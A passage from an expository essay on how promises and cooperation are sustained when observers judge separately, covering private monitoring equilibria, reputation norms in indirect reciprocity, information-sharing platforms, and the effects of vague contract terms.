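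If the evidence is close enough to public, a plan survives as long as it depends only on a fixed number of recent verdicts and gives every player a definite reason to follow it. Most plans with a longer memory can fail under even a small amount of private judgement. One example is the permanent trigger strategy, in which a single bad verdict ends cooperation for good. Suppose B and C read the same monthly report and reach the same verdict 99 per cent of the time. Over five years, the chance that they disagree at least once is about 45 per cent. Under the trigger strategy, a disagreement in the first year can leave one firm withdrawn and the other still cooperating in the fifth, and no later good report will bring the withdrawn firm back. If the firms consider only the last two reports, the chance that a disagreement affects them in any given month is about 2 per cent.

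Observers who want to punish together therefore have a reason to let old grievances expire. They still need to interpret new evidence the same way, which is hard when the promise is vague, as in the earlier dispute over whether thirty days was "prompt".

### Strategies that do not depend on what others saw

Another approach is to make each party's best action the same whatever the others saw. Economists call equilibria with this property belief-free. In *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Ely and Välimäki (1999) used such strategies to prove a folk theorem for patient players whose private evidence is accurate enough, even if their errors are independent.

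*Repeated multimarket contact with observation errors* (Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues, 2016) describes Ely and Välimäki's strategy as a variant of tit for tat, the strategy of copying the partner's last move. To apply the variant to the running game, suppose A and B each read the other's conduct correctly 90 per cent of the time, and δ = 0.9. Each firm starts by sending warnings. After a bad reading, it stops with a probability of about 8 per cent. While silent, it resumes with the same probability after each good reading.

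These odds make each firm exactly indifferent between sending a warning and staying silent. Silence saves A the cost of 1 but raises the chance of a bad reading by 0.8. A bad reading has an 8 per cent chance of making B stop, and having B silent instead of cooperative lowers the value of A's future by 17.5. Discounted by one month, the expected loss is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.079 × 17.5 ≈ 1.

If B is already silent, a warning from A lowers A's payoff by 1 and raises the chance that B resumes by just enough to make up for it. So A never has to guess what B saw. The average payoff is about 1.88 a month, which is also the most the firms could get from a shared bulletin with a 10 per cent false alarm rate and a 90 per cent detection rate. A δ of about 0.42 is enough, according to Iwasaki and colleagues' formula.

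In theory, then, private monitoring barely reduces these firms' payoffs. But a firm that is always indifferent has no positive reason to follow the plan. Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, considers a large population in which a few members experiment with other strategies. In a population of these firms, one that never sends a warning does as well as the others when it meets a firm that follows the plan, and better when it meets another silent firm. More firms therefore stop sending warnings, until nobody cooperates.

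The exact probability also depends on how patient the firms are. At δ = 0.95 it is about 4 per cent instead of 8, so firms that don't know each other's δ cannot calculate it. *Blackwell equilibria in repeated games*, a paper by Satoru Takahashi and co-authors, considers only strategies that remain optimal for all sufficiently high discount factors at once. Under this restriction, players in a prisoner's dilemma never cooperate if private errors are independent.

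People do not seem to behave as these strategies require either. In the running game, raising accuracy from 90 to 99 per cent lowers the required probability of punishing a bad reading from about 8 to 6 per cent, because a breach is easier to detect. Heller cites an experiment by Hitoshi Matsushima, Tomomi Tanaka and Tomohisa Toyama in which people retaliated more severely when their evidence was more accurate.

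*Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya 2022) proves that cooperation is possible far more generally. Its theorem covers almost all two-player games in which each player can receive enough different signals, and it does not require communication or a public coin flip. But Iwasaki and colleagues, writing about an earlier general theorem, called its strategies "excessively complicated" and noted that they require almost complete patience. Customers, employees and business partners are unlikely to follow strategies that complicated or to be that patient. Such theorems show that cooperation is possible when observers judge separately, but they give little reason to expect it.

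### Announcing what each observer saw

A simpler remedy is for observers to share what they saw. In the first example, where A breaks its promise in 5 per cent of months and each observer is right 90 per cent of the time, B can be only 32 per cent sure that an apparent breach was real. If B and C learn that they both saw one, they can be 81 per cent sure, and each knows that the other is equally sure.

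Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, constructed equilibria in which players announce what they observed and then base their cooperation on the announcements. The announcements serve as public evidence, so the players can start and end punishments together. Olivier Compte published a related result the same year.

The players must also be willing to tell the truth. In Bhaskar and van Damme's example, a trader who received bad fruit could telephone to complain, but both traders would then lose the second round of trade. Since the trader believes the fruit spoiled by accident, it is better to keep quiet. Kandori and Matsushima's main result avoids this problem by requiring at least three players. The group uses a player's report to judge others, and that player's own future payoff does not depend on what they report. As with public evidence,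 the reports must also reveal whose conduct fell short. *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya 2012) makes a weaker assumption, that the evidence can distinguish each player's possible actions, but its theorem covers only outcomes that are better for everyone than a one-shot equilibrium.

Strategies that use communication can pass a stability test that belief-free strategies fail. Heller notes that in equilibria like Kandori and Matsushima's, players do better by keeping the promise and are indifferent only about what they report, so a group of liars gains no advantage. He found no mechanism in the literature that produces stable cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma without communication when private errors are independent.

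But if B's report cannot affect its own payoff, B has no reason to tell the truth either. Friendship with A or fear of a lawsuit could easily determine what B reports. B also has no reason to spend money finding out what A did.

McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2024), in *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication*, therefore set a stricter requirement. After every public history, a player who chooses a different action, or sends a different report that would affect what happens next, must lose at least a fixed amount. They show that a folk theorem still holds under certain conditions on all players' reports taken together, which let the group check each report against the others.

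Such a check can encourage honest reporting when observers tend to make the same errors. Suppose everyone expects A to comply, each observer errs 10 per cent of the time, and B receives a small bonus whenever its report matches C's. If their errors are independent, B expects C to see compliance 90 per cent of the time whatever B saw, so B always reports compliance. Now suppose they read the same ambiguous document, which gives their errors a correlation of 0.5. If B sees a breach, the chance that C saw one too is 55 per cent. If B sees compliance, the chance that C did too is 95 per cent. In both cases, an honest report is more likely to earn B the bonus, as long as B expects C to be honest. But observers could also collect the bonus every time if they all reported compliance regardless of what they saw.

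### Firms that share security information

Naghizadeh and Liu also applied Kandori and Matsushima's theorem to their model of security information sharing. By July 2015, a US government effort to encourage such sharing had led to 125 agreements, with another 156 under negotiation. Firms cannot easily verify what others disclose. In the model, each firm watches the others from outside and may find signs of an unreported break-in, a hidden flaw or an invented incident. Each judges for itself whether another firm has been honest, and the firms' errors are independent.

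Naghizadeh and Liu show that a platform on which firms post their opinions of one another can replace the public rating described earlier, if there are more than two firms and they are patient enough. With N firms, up to N − 1 others can report on each one. Picking one of the eligible reports at random is enough for their proof and makes the platform equivalent to a public monitor as accurate as a single firm.

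Combining the reports would work better. Suppose five firms use the platform, each with a 10 per cent false alarm rate and a 60 per cent detection rate. If they punish a firm only when at least two of the other four accuse it, the false alarm rate falls to about 5 per cent and the detection rate rises to 82 per cent. Naghizadeh and Liu leave open which way of combining reports would require the least patience.

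Real firms could build such a platform more easily than they could calculate belief-free strategies, but honest reporting is harder to guarantee. Naghizadeh and Liu note that a firm might hide a way of stopping an attack, hoping to win customers from a rival that suffers one. The same motive could lead it to accuse the rival falsely. Errors are also unlikely to be independent if firms buy their scans from the same supplier. Shared errors would make it easier to reward honest reports, but five firms with the same faulty scan would have little more evidence than one.

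A platform also lets firms act at the same time, which matters even when all accusations are true. Vilaça and Rodrigues (2013), in *On the Effectiveness of Punishments in a Repeated Epidemic Dissemination Game*, study computers that pass messages to their neighbours in a network. When one stops forwarding messages, its neighbours can punish it by sending it nothing, but they may hear of its conduct at different times. Suppose a computer has three neighbours, each with a 90 per cent chance of passing on any given message. It normally receives 99.9 per cent of messages. If the neighbours cut it off for a day each, on different days, it loses in total less than 3 per cent of one day's messages. If they all cut it off on the same day, it receives nothing that day. Vilaça and Rodrigues conclude that the neighbours' punishments should overlap for at least about as long as the slowest accusation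 takes to arrive.

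## How disagreement about one act spreads through a community

When observers judge a promisor separately, some withdraw their cooperation and others do not. Other people then judge the withdrawal too. A customer who leaves a firm because she believes it broke its promise may look principled to those who agree with her and disloyal to those who don't. Biologists and economists study such judgements in models of indirect reciprocity, where people sustain cooperation by helping those whom third parties have seen behave well.

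Most of these models use a donation game. In each round, two members of a group meet at random, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor chooses whether to give up c so that the recipient gains b. The other members watch and revise their opinion of the donor. Members use an assessment rule to assign a good or bad reputation based on an observed act, and an action rule to decide whom to help. The examples below keep c = 1 and b = 3 from the running game.

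### Justified and unjustified refusals

Under image scoring, the simplest assessment rule, anyone who helps is good and anyone who refuses is bad. Like the earlier public record that showed only whether a member had helped, this rule damages the reputation of people who punish a breacher by refusing to help. Uchida and Sasaki (2013), in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*, explain that bad reputations then spread from one refuser to the next until nobody has a good reputation.

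Observers can avoid this by considering the recipient's reputation. In work published in 2004 and 2006, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched all 4,096 combinations of a rule for how to act and a rule for judging others' acts. Reputations were either good or bad, and observers could consider the act and both parties' reputations. Under eight of the combinations, now called the "leading eight", everyone kept cooperating and no one could do better by acting differently.

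Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, list what the eight norms have in common. Good people help each other and stay good by doing so. Anyone who refuses to help a good person becomes bad, but a good person may refuse to help a bad one without losing standing. A bad person can become good again by helping a good one.

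The eight rules differ in how observers judge other acts towards bad people. Under Simple Standing, observers approve of whatever a donor does to a bad recipient. Under Stern Judging, they approve if the donor refuses to help and condemn the donor for helping.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that the whole group shares one opinion of each member. Errors then do limited harm. According to Glynatsi and colleagues, donors will help good recipients if

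(chance of a good reputation after helping − chance after refusing) × value of a good reputation > c.

Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, a good reputation is worth b, because it brings one act of help on average before the holder's next act replaces it. If the group's verdict is wrong with probability μ, donors keep helping as long as (1 − 2μ)b > c. With b = 3 and c = 1, this means fewer than a third of verdicts can be wrong. At an error rate of 10 per cent, 90 per cent of people have a good reputation under Stern Judging.

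### One mistake, step by step

Suppose that the 50 members of a group judge separately. They all follow Stern Judging and think well of one another until Bob misreads something Ann did and decides that she is bad.

Ann asks Bob for help, and he refuses. He thinks Ann is a bad person, so he believes he is right to refuse her. Carol sees the refusal, but she still thinks well of Ann, so she condemns Bob for refusing a good person.

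Later, Bob asks Carol for help, and she turns him away. Most onlookers share her opinion of Bob and approve. But if each member sees only nine meetings in ten, about five people missed Bob's refusal and still think well of him. When they see Carol turn him away, they condemn her, as does Bob. If Carol then asks one of them for help, that person will refuse, and most of the group will condemn the refusal. Bob made the only mistake, since everyone else correctly applied the same rule to what they had seen.

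Bob's mistake might also have disappeared before it did any damage. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, calculated how likely this is in a group where everyone sees every meeting and nobody makes a second mistake. The outcome depends on Ann's next meeting, in which she is equally likely to be the donor or the recipient. If she is the donor, she helps someone Bob thinks well of, and he changes his mind about her. If she is the recipient, people come to disagree about the donor too. Bob condemns anyone who helps her, and if he is the donor, he refuses to help her and everyone else condemns him.

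From then on, the number of disputed reputations is always as likely to rise as to fall. A group of 50 returns to full agreement 98 per cent of the time, after an average of about 175 meetings. In the remaining 2 per cent, Bob comes to think everyone else is bad, they all think he is bad, and nothing either side does can change this.

Under Simple Standing, Bob would not condemn people for helping Ann, so the disagreement could spread only if he himself refused to help her. The group would always recover, after an average of 49 to 57 meetings.

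In practice, people go on making mistakes. If each of the 50 members misreads 5 per cent of acts, the group makes 2.5 new mistakes per meeting, or more than 400 in the time it would take to recover from the first one under Stern Judging.

### When the mistakes keep coming

Uchida and Sasaki proved that under Stern Judging, any rate of error or missed observation eventually leaves each person with a good reputation among a random half of the group. In one of their simulations, 100 people each missed 1 per cent of meetings and misjudged 1 per cent of those they saw. After 50 meetings they still agreed about almost everyone, but after 5,000 their opinions were completely disordered. Uchida and Sasaki attribute this to the lack of any way to repair a difference of opinion. Two observers who disagree about a recipient will also disagree about the donor, whether or not the donor helps. Once opinions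 are random, helping and refusing each win the approval of half the group, so nobody gains by helping.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022), in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, worked out how reputations are distributed when donors fail to act as they intended 10 per cent of the time and observers misjudge 10 per cent of acts. In a group of 500 that follows Stern Judging, almost everyone is considered good by 45 to 55 per cent of the others. If members shared one verdict on each act, with the same rate of misjudgement, everyone would consider the same 90 per cent of people good.

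Simple Standing works better on average but divides the group. According to Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's formulas, about 71 per cent of people are considered good by nine in ten observers, while about 13 per cent are considered good by fewer than two in ten. The people in this minority have refused to help someone with a good reputation. Some did so by mistake, but others, like Bob, sincerely held an opinion that few people shared.

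Image scoring prevents disagreements from spreading because observers judge an act without needing an opinion of the recipient. But Fujimoto and Ohtsuki show that under image scoring, half of the group's members each have a bad reputation with nine in ten observers. Observers need context to recognise a justified refusal to help, but if they disagree about the context, they will disagree about the refusal too.

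Hilbe and colleagues compared all eight rules, testing each one in a group of 90. A third of the members followed the rule, a third helped everyone and a third helped no one. Each member saw 90 per cent of meetings and misread 5 per cent of the acts they saw. The table shows the verdicts on which the rules differ, followed by the share of each type of member that the rule's followers considered good.

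| Rule | Good person helps a bad one | Bad person helps a bad one | Bad person refuses a bad one | Followers seen as good | People who never help seen as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (Standing) | good | good | bad | 88% | 8% |
| L2 (Consistent Standing) | bad | good | bad | 57% | 10% |
| L3 (Simple Standing) | good | good | good | 90% | 31% |
| L4 | good | bad | good | 87% | 31% |
| L5 | bad | good | good | 65% | 42% |
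| L6 (Stern Judging) | bad | bad | good | 50% | 50% |
| L7 (Staying) | good | bad | bad | 86% | 5% |
| L8 (Judging) | bad | bad | bad | 0% | 0% |

People stop thinking well of one another when they follow any of the four rules that require condemning a good person for helping a bad one. Lee, Murase and Baek (2021), in *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, also identify this judgment as crucial, using a model in which reputations can take any value between 0 and 1. By their formula, small doubts about people's reputations grow under these four rules but, to a first approximation, stay the same size under the others.

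People who never help do best under L3 to L6, because they can earn a good reputation just by refusing to help one another. Only Standing and Staying avoid both problems.

Even so, these two rules do not reliably protect cooperation. Followers of Standing consider 97 per cent of the people who help everyone to be good, but only 88 per cent of their fellow followers. People who help everyone never have to defend an unpopular refusal, so not punishing at all may be safer for one's reputation.

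Hilbe and colleagues tested which rules would last by letting a group of 50 imitate whoever was earning the most, with help worth five times as much to the recipient as the helper gave up. Followers of Standing were replaced by people who helped everyone, who were then replaced by people who helped no one. The group followed Standing 30 per cent of the time and Staying 24 per cent. It followed Consistent Standing 89 per cent of the time, but followers of that rule misjudged each other so often that cooperation rarely exceeded 65 per cent. The other five rules sustained no cooperation.

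Disagreement can also split a community into hostile camps, as it did when Bob fell out with everyone else. This can happen under L4, L6, L7 and L8, where observers give a bad person no credit for helping another bad person. Members of a rival camp therefore can't improve their reputation outside it by helping each other. Under the other four rules, such help would restore their reputation. Le and Baek (2025), in *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness*, describe earlier work in which a society split into many antagonistic groups under Judging.

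### Forgiveness, finer scores and gossip

If harsh verdicts cause these splits, observers might do better to forgive some apparent offences. Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, using a group of 90 with the same three types of people and an error rate of 5 per cent. Followers of Standing had a 5 per cent chance of judging someone good when they would normally have judged that person bad.

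Private forgiveness made matters worse. The share of people who never helped but still had a good name rose from 7.5 to 13.9 per cent, and followers thought slightly worse of each other. Private forgiveness creates new disagreement because an observer who forgives an offender will go on to help or defend someone the rest of the group considers bad. She will also condemn those who refuse to help the offender, although they were following the rule. In the earlier example of the fruit traders, forgiveness worked because a public coin toss let both sides forgive at the same time.

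Schmid and colleagues also let followers occasionally help people they considered bad. This kind of generosity did slightly better, reducing the share of fellow followers with a bad reputation from 11.6 to 10.9 per cent, because a donor who helps someone others think well of avoids their disapproval. It increased cooperation under only a few of the rules and never produced full cooperation when observers made errors.

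Another approach is to replace the choice between good and bad with a score. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023), each observer adds a point for every act that is good under the rule and subtracts one for every bad act, on a scale such as −5 to 5. People with a score of zero or more count as good. Four of the leading eight sustained cooperation rates well above 75 per cent, even when observers misread 10 per cent of acts. Groups also recovered from a single disagreement more often and in fewer meetings.

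A simple case shows why scores help. Suppose Ann always helps, everyone agrees that the recipients are good, and Bob misreads 10 per cent of her actions. If Bob can only rate her good or bad, he thinks she is bad 10 per cent of the time, whereas on the scale from −5 to 5 her score falls below zero only about two times in a million.

But the same tolerance protects people who occasionally cheat. If Ann refuses a quarter of the good people who ask her for help, Bob sees a refusal 30 per cent of the time. If reputations were only good or bad, he would consider her bad 30 per cent of the time, but with scores he would do so only 0.6 per cent of the time. Someone with the highest score can refuse five times in a row and still count as good. The populations in which Schmid and colleagues tracked reputations included people who always help and people who never do, but no one who exploited a good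 score in this way. Their observers also use the same scale and agree on how many offences make someone bad.

Gossip can directly reduce the disagreement. Hilbe and colleagues cite an experiment in which gossip changed people's opinions and brought their behaviour into line, even though they had all seen the same act. Their model does not include communication, but a news report on it, *Scientists develop new and more realistic model of human interaction* (2018), mentions early numerical evidence from the team that communication reduces errors and increases cooperation.

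How much gossip helps depends on whether its sources are independent. If two observers each misread 10 per cent of acts independently, they disagree about 18 per cent of them. Suppose each observer asks two other witnesses and adopts the majority view of the three. If the four witnesses are different people who also misread 10 per cent of acts independently, each observer is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time, and the two disagree about 5.4 per cent of acts. If both observers instead believe the same witness, they never disagree, but they are still wrong 10 per cent of the time. Gossip from a single source can therefore lead a group to agree on a false accusation or a false excuse.

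### Missed acts, forgotten names and careless observers

Observers may also lack information. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, studied two ways this can happen when the whole group shares its opinions. In one, the group sees only some of each donor's acts, and the acts it misses leave the donor's reputation unchanged. This doesn't affect whether cooperation is stable, as long as donors care as much about later payoffs as about immediate ones. If the group sees only half of all acts, a donor who refuses to help is half as likely to lose a good reputation, but the loss lasts twice as long, so the two effects cancel out.

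This result holds only when opinion is shared. In Uchida and Sasaki's model, where each observer misses different acts, missing even 1 per cent of meetings makes opinions under Stern Judging random.

In Kim and Murase's other case, the group sometimes has no record of a recipient's reputation. Donors then have to give the recipient the benefit of the doubt, so a bad name does less harm. If the record is available with probability r, a donor who refuses to help loses at most rb in future help, so cooperation requires rb > c. With b = 3 and c = 1, the record has to be available more than a third of the time. Kim and Murase found that cooperation can last with records available less often if people accept a loss to harm those with a bad name instead of just refusing to help them.

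Observers also differ in how carefully they judge. In Le and Baek's model, each of 100 people has a separate error rate between 0 and 50 per cent. Under Simple Standing, their approximation implies that even an observer who never makes a mistake thinks badly of about a quarter of the group, because other people's errors have led them to refuse to help people she considers good.

Judging performed worst in the simulations with equal error rates, but Le and Baek found that it penalises careless observers more heavily than the other rules do, and they suggest that this could protect a group against error. However, a group gains little from more careful members if hardly anyone cooperates.

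### Promisors who contest their reputation

These models leave out much of what happens when someone accuses a large organisation of breaking a promise. Most assume that everyone follows the same assessment rule, but Glynatsi and colleagues note mixed evidence on whether people accept even a justified refusal as justified. Most also consider only interactions between two people. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied joint projects with three or four members, where everyone shared the same opinion of each member. Under the most robust rules, good members contributed if all the others were good but not if exactly one was bad. If opinions were private and each member wrongly considered 10 per cent of the others bad, any given member of a four-person project would see at least one bad partner 27 per cent of the time.

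The most important omission from the standard models is power. In these models, Ann cannot reply to an accusation, everyone's opinion counts equally, and nobody depends on her more than on anyone else. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, come closer to modelling a strategic actor. They trained a program to maximise its own payoff in a group where each recipient publicly rates the donor. The program learned whom to help and how to rate others, taking into account how its ratings would influence the group's later behaviour. It earned 99 per cent of what full cooperation would bring. But it was an ordinary member of the group and could not campaign against a bad rating of itself.

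We can use the running numbers to estimate what such a campaign might achieve. Suppose Ann is now a large company that Bob believes broke its promise, but its publicity has convinced a share g of the community that it did nothing wrong. If Bob refuses to deal with the company, he saves 1, but the convinced share condemns him and he loses 3g in future help. Under Simple Standing, nobody would condemn him for continuing to deal with the company, so he refuses only if 3g is less than 1. The company can therefore stop the sanction by persuading just over a third of the community.

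Under Stern Judging, people who still blame the company would condemn Bob for dealing with it, which would cost him 3(1 − g). He therefore refuses as long as 3g < 1 + 3(1 − g), so the company has to persuade two-thirds of the community before he will deal with it. But condemning those who deal with an offender also makes disagreement spread quickly under this rule. Simple Standing limits the damage from Bob's mistakes but makes it easier for a guilty company to escape punishment.

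The company's position is even stronger if Bob depends on it, so that cutting ties would lower his payoff by 2 instead of raising it by 1. Under Simple Standing, he would never cut ties, even if everyone agreed that the company had broken its promise. Under Stern Judging, he would do so only if the company had convinced fewer than one person in six.

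## When the terms themselves are vague

When a promise is vague, people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it was broken. Firms A and B, for example, agreed that a warning was sent after thirty days but disagreed about whether that was "prompt".

A promise to send warnings within seven days is a rule, because it defines a breach in advance. A promise to send them promptly, or to give an AI model "adequate safeguards", is a standard, because people must decide afterwards whether the conduct was good enough. Kaplow (2015) treats the choice between rules and standards separately from the question of precision. For example, a seven-day deadline for every flaw is less precise than a rule that allows two days for flaws that criminals already exploit and thirty days for the rest, but readers can apply both without much argument.

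A court can eventually rule on what a legal standard requires, but the meaning of a standard in a voluntary commitment can stay unsettled for as long as the commitment lasts.

### Why promisors choose vague words

Some vagueness is hard to avoid. When firms A and B promise to warn each other of serious flaws, they cannot foresee every kind of flaw their engineers will find, and any fixed deadline may turn out to be absurd for some flaws. They may also honestly understand a word in the promise differently and not notice until a case comes up.

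Vague words also let parties agree when exact words would not. Suppose A will not accept a deadline shorter than ten days and B will not accept one longer than seven. Both can still promise to act "promptly", because each expects its own reading to prevail. They will have the argument later, when one of them is already suspected of a breach.

Or A may want vague terms so that, if the promise becomes burdensome, it can adopt a looser reading instead of admitting to a breach. A could ask for an explicit exception at the start, but B might then guess that A expects to need it.

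Leaving terms open can also make both parties better off. Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, argue that when outsiders cannot verify some part of the parties' performance, it is often best to leave other parts unspecified, even verifiable ones. Suppose A writes a report for B about a flaw. A careful report costs A 1 more than a careless one, and only B can tell the difference. B can then spend a day on follow-up tests, which anyone can verify. The tests cost B 1 and are worth 2 to A. They are worth 3 to B after a careful report and nothing after a careless one.

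If the contract obliges B to run the tests, A gets 2 from a careless report and 1 from a careful one, so it writes a careless one and B loses 1. If the contract leaves the tests to B's discretion, B runs them only after a careful report. A then gets 1 from a careful report and 0 from a careless one, so it writes a careful one and B gets 2. Leaving the term open raises their combined payoff from 1 to 3.

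Exact terms can also draw effort away from whatever they omit. Salespeople paid only for their own sales have no financial reason to help colleagues, and a company that publishes a detailed list of safety checks may do those checks and neglect other precautions.

But discretion helps in the example only because A and B agree on whether the report was careful. If A thinks it was careful and B disagrees, A will see B's refusal to run the tests as unfair.

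### How open terms breed grievances

Hart and Moore (2008), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, built a theory of such grievances. They distinguish between keeping to the letter of a contract, which a court can enforce, and keeping to its spirit, which a court can't. A caterer who feels cheated may still deliver the wedding cake but skimp on the ingredients, or refuse to talk through last-minute changes. Hart and Moore call this "shading". They assume that each party feels entitled to the best outcome the contract allows and shades in proportion to how far the actual outcome falls short.

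Suppose a buyer values an item at 100, it costs the seller nothing, and the contract leaves the price open. If they settle on a price p, the buyer feels short-changed by p, having hoped to pay nothing, and the seller by 100 − p. Each then harms the other by θ times its own grievance, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The total harm is

θp + θ(100 − p) = 100θ.

At θ = 0.2, the buyer and seller lose 20 of the 100 at any price, because a higher price annoys the buyer as much as it calms the seller. If they had fixed any price in advance, in a competitive market that both accept as fair, neither would have had reason to hope for a better one, and they would have lost nothing.

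A fixed price also causes problems when circumstances change. In one of Hart and Moore's examples, an item either is worth 9 to the buyer and costs the seller nothing, or is worth 20 and costs 10. No single price suits both cases, but a range from 9 to 10 does. Neither side has reason to feel resentful, because in each case only one price in the range is acceptable to both. If the item might also be worth 20 and cost nothing, any price in the range is acceptable in that case, but the parties can quarrel over a difference of at most 1. By the same reasoning, firms that need some flexibility would do better to promise a warning "within five to ten days" than "promptly".

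The parties could also explain in advance how they will use their discretion. Hart and Moore think this can work for plain events, such as rain at a wedding, but not when the outcome depends on something as subjective as a seller's effort. In those cases, people can convince themselves that the facts favour them. Hart and Moore add that much of their analysis also applies to agreements that are not legally binding.

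When Hart and Moore published the theory, no experiment directly supported its assumptions about entitlement. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, tested them with students in Zurich. Buyers chose either a rigid contract with one price or a flexible contract that let them pick a price later from a range up to 140. Sellers competed for the contracts in an auction that set the rigid price or the bottom of the range. The seller's cost then turned out to be 20 in four cases out of five and 80 in the rest. When it was 80, a rigid price was too low for trade. Finally, the seller chose between normal quality, worth 140 to the buyer, and low quality, worth 100. Low quality cost the seller 5 more, so a seller who cared only about money would never choose it.

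If all sellers were like that, buyers would earn an average of 93 from flexible contracts and 86 from rigid ones, but they actually earned 68.9 and 77.9. When costs were low, sellers delivered normal quality in 94 per cent of rigid contracts but only 75 per cent of flexible ones, even though buyers paid about 51 under flexible contracts and 41 under rigid ones. Sellers also earned about 50 per cent more from flexible contracts, so low earnings do not explain the difference. Fehr and colleagues re-formed the groups at random every round, which left sellers little chance to build a reputation or to change a particular buyer's behaviour by punishing them.

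Two variations of the experiment help explain the result. When Fehr and colleagues lowered the top of the price range from 140 to 95, sellers shaded less. When the researchers set the terms at random instead of by auction, many sellers began to shade under rigid contracts too. Precise terms prevented resentment only if competition had made them seem fair. A company usually writes its voluntary commitments alone, so wording them precisely may do less to prevent resentment. The experiment also tested an unambiguous price range rather than a word whose meaning was in dispute.

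### The pull of the most lenient reading

Vague wording can also change how much a promisor does. Suppose a company promises "adequate" effort on safety, and each unit of effort costs it 1. Everyone can see exactly how much effort it made, but they disagree about how much the promise required. Their readings are spread evenly between 40 and 80, and each reader condemns the company if its effort falls below her own reading. For an effort e in this range, the share who condemn it is

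(80 − e) / 40.

Suppose the sanction would cost the company 100, more than the 80 needed to satisfy every reader, but takes effect only if enough readers condemn the company, just as B and C could make A pay only if both suspended their dealings. If the sanction requires a share s of readers, the company is safe once its effort exceeds 80 − 40s. If half must condemn it, the company is safe with an effort of just over 60. If 90 per cent must condemn it, just over 44 is enough.

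The table shows how the safe effort depends on the spread of readings around 60. Where readings differ, the company has to do slightly more than the figure shown.

| Readings of the promise | 10% must condemn | 50% must condemn | 90% must condemn |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 50 to 70 | 68 | 60 | 52 |
| 40 to 80 | 76 | 60 | 44 |
| 20 to 100 | 92 | 60 | 28 |

The number of readers who must condemn a company makes no difference when its promise is precise, because they all condemn the same conduct. If the promise is vague and a sanction requires 90 per cent of readers to condemn the company, it can stop at an effort of just over 44, even though almost nine in ten readers think it broke its word. Choosing looser words, so that readings range from 20 to 100, lowers the safe effort to 28.

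Vague terms can also work against the promisor. If a tenth of readers are enough to impose the sanction, the company has to satisfy nearly all of them and does more than it would under a precise promise. The same happens if readers act alone, so that the sanction grows in proportion to the number who condemn. An effort of 60 instead of 80 would then save the company 20 but add 50 in sanctions, so it would meet even the strictest reading. A company is drawn towards the most lenient reading when the terms are vague and the sanction also needs broad agreement.

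*Vague lies and lax standards of proof* (Drugov and Troya‐Martinez, 2019) models a seller who can exaggerate, be imprecise, or both, and whom an authority may fine for misleading buyers. In the model, the more proof the authority requires, the more the seller exaggerates and the less precise the advice becomes. An earlier version of the paper, *Vague Lies* (Drugov and Troya Martinez), finds that imprecise advice makes a conviction less likely but increases the fine if the seller is convicted.

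### How people use vagueness

The company in this example works out exactly how little it can do. Ordinary people also behave worse when they have an excuse, even if nobody can punish them. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) asked participants to choose between two payoffs: $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. When the payoffs were clear, 74 per cent chose the equal split.

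In another version, a coin toss had decided whether to swap the stranger's two payoffs. If they were swapped, the $6 option was best for both people. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button, but about half chose not to. When the payoffs had not been swapped, only 37 per cent of participants chose the equal split. Dana and his co-authors concluded that many people had behaved fairly in the plain version mainly because they disliked appearing unfair to others or to themselves.

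Perhaps some participants didn't bother to click. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, had participants open one of two folders, so staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out. The share who chose the equal split still fell from 78 to 22 per cent, though these figures are rough because there were only 54 students. The average effect across later experiments is smaller. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, combined results from 6,531 participants and found that 40 per cent avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points lower than when participants were given the information.

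Precise wording can create an excuse of this kind too. *Shaping of Information Flow in Law and Life* (2026) notes that people who are liable for what they know might choose not to learn. A firm that promises to report every serious flaw it knows about has a reason to run fewer scans. A vague word would let the firm's managers look at all the facts and still excuse themselves by picking a reading under which they had done enough. The experiments did not test this directly, since they hid consequences instead of making a promise vague.

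Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010) tested vague language in *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*. Two players could each contribute to a joint project whose value was low, intermediate or high, with equal probability. Only one of them, the leader, knew the value. The leader chose whether to contribute and sent a message about the value, and then the follower chose whether to contribute. At a low value it was best for nobody to contribute, and at a high value each player gained by contributing, regardless of what the other did. At the intermediate value they faced a prisoner's dilemma. A selfish follower who knew the value would not contribute, so the leader had a reason to hide it.

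When leaders had to name a single value, they often lied when it was intermediate and said it was high. They lied much less when they could also name several values or leave the message blank. Many instead sent a blank message or said truthfully that the value was "intermediate or high". But when the value was high, most leaders said so. A vague message was therefore a sign of the intermediate value, and a careful follower would have stopped contributing. The followers did not seem to notice, and contributed about as often as they did when there were no messages.

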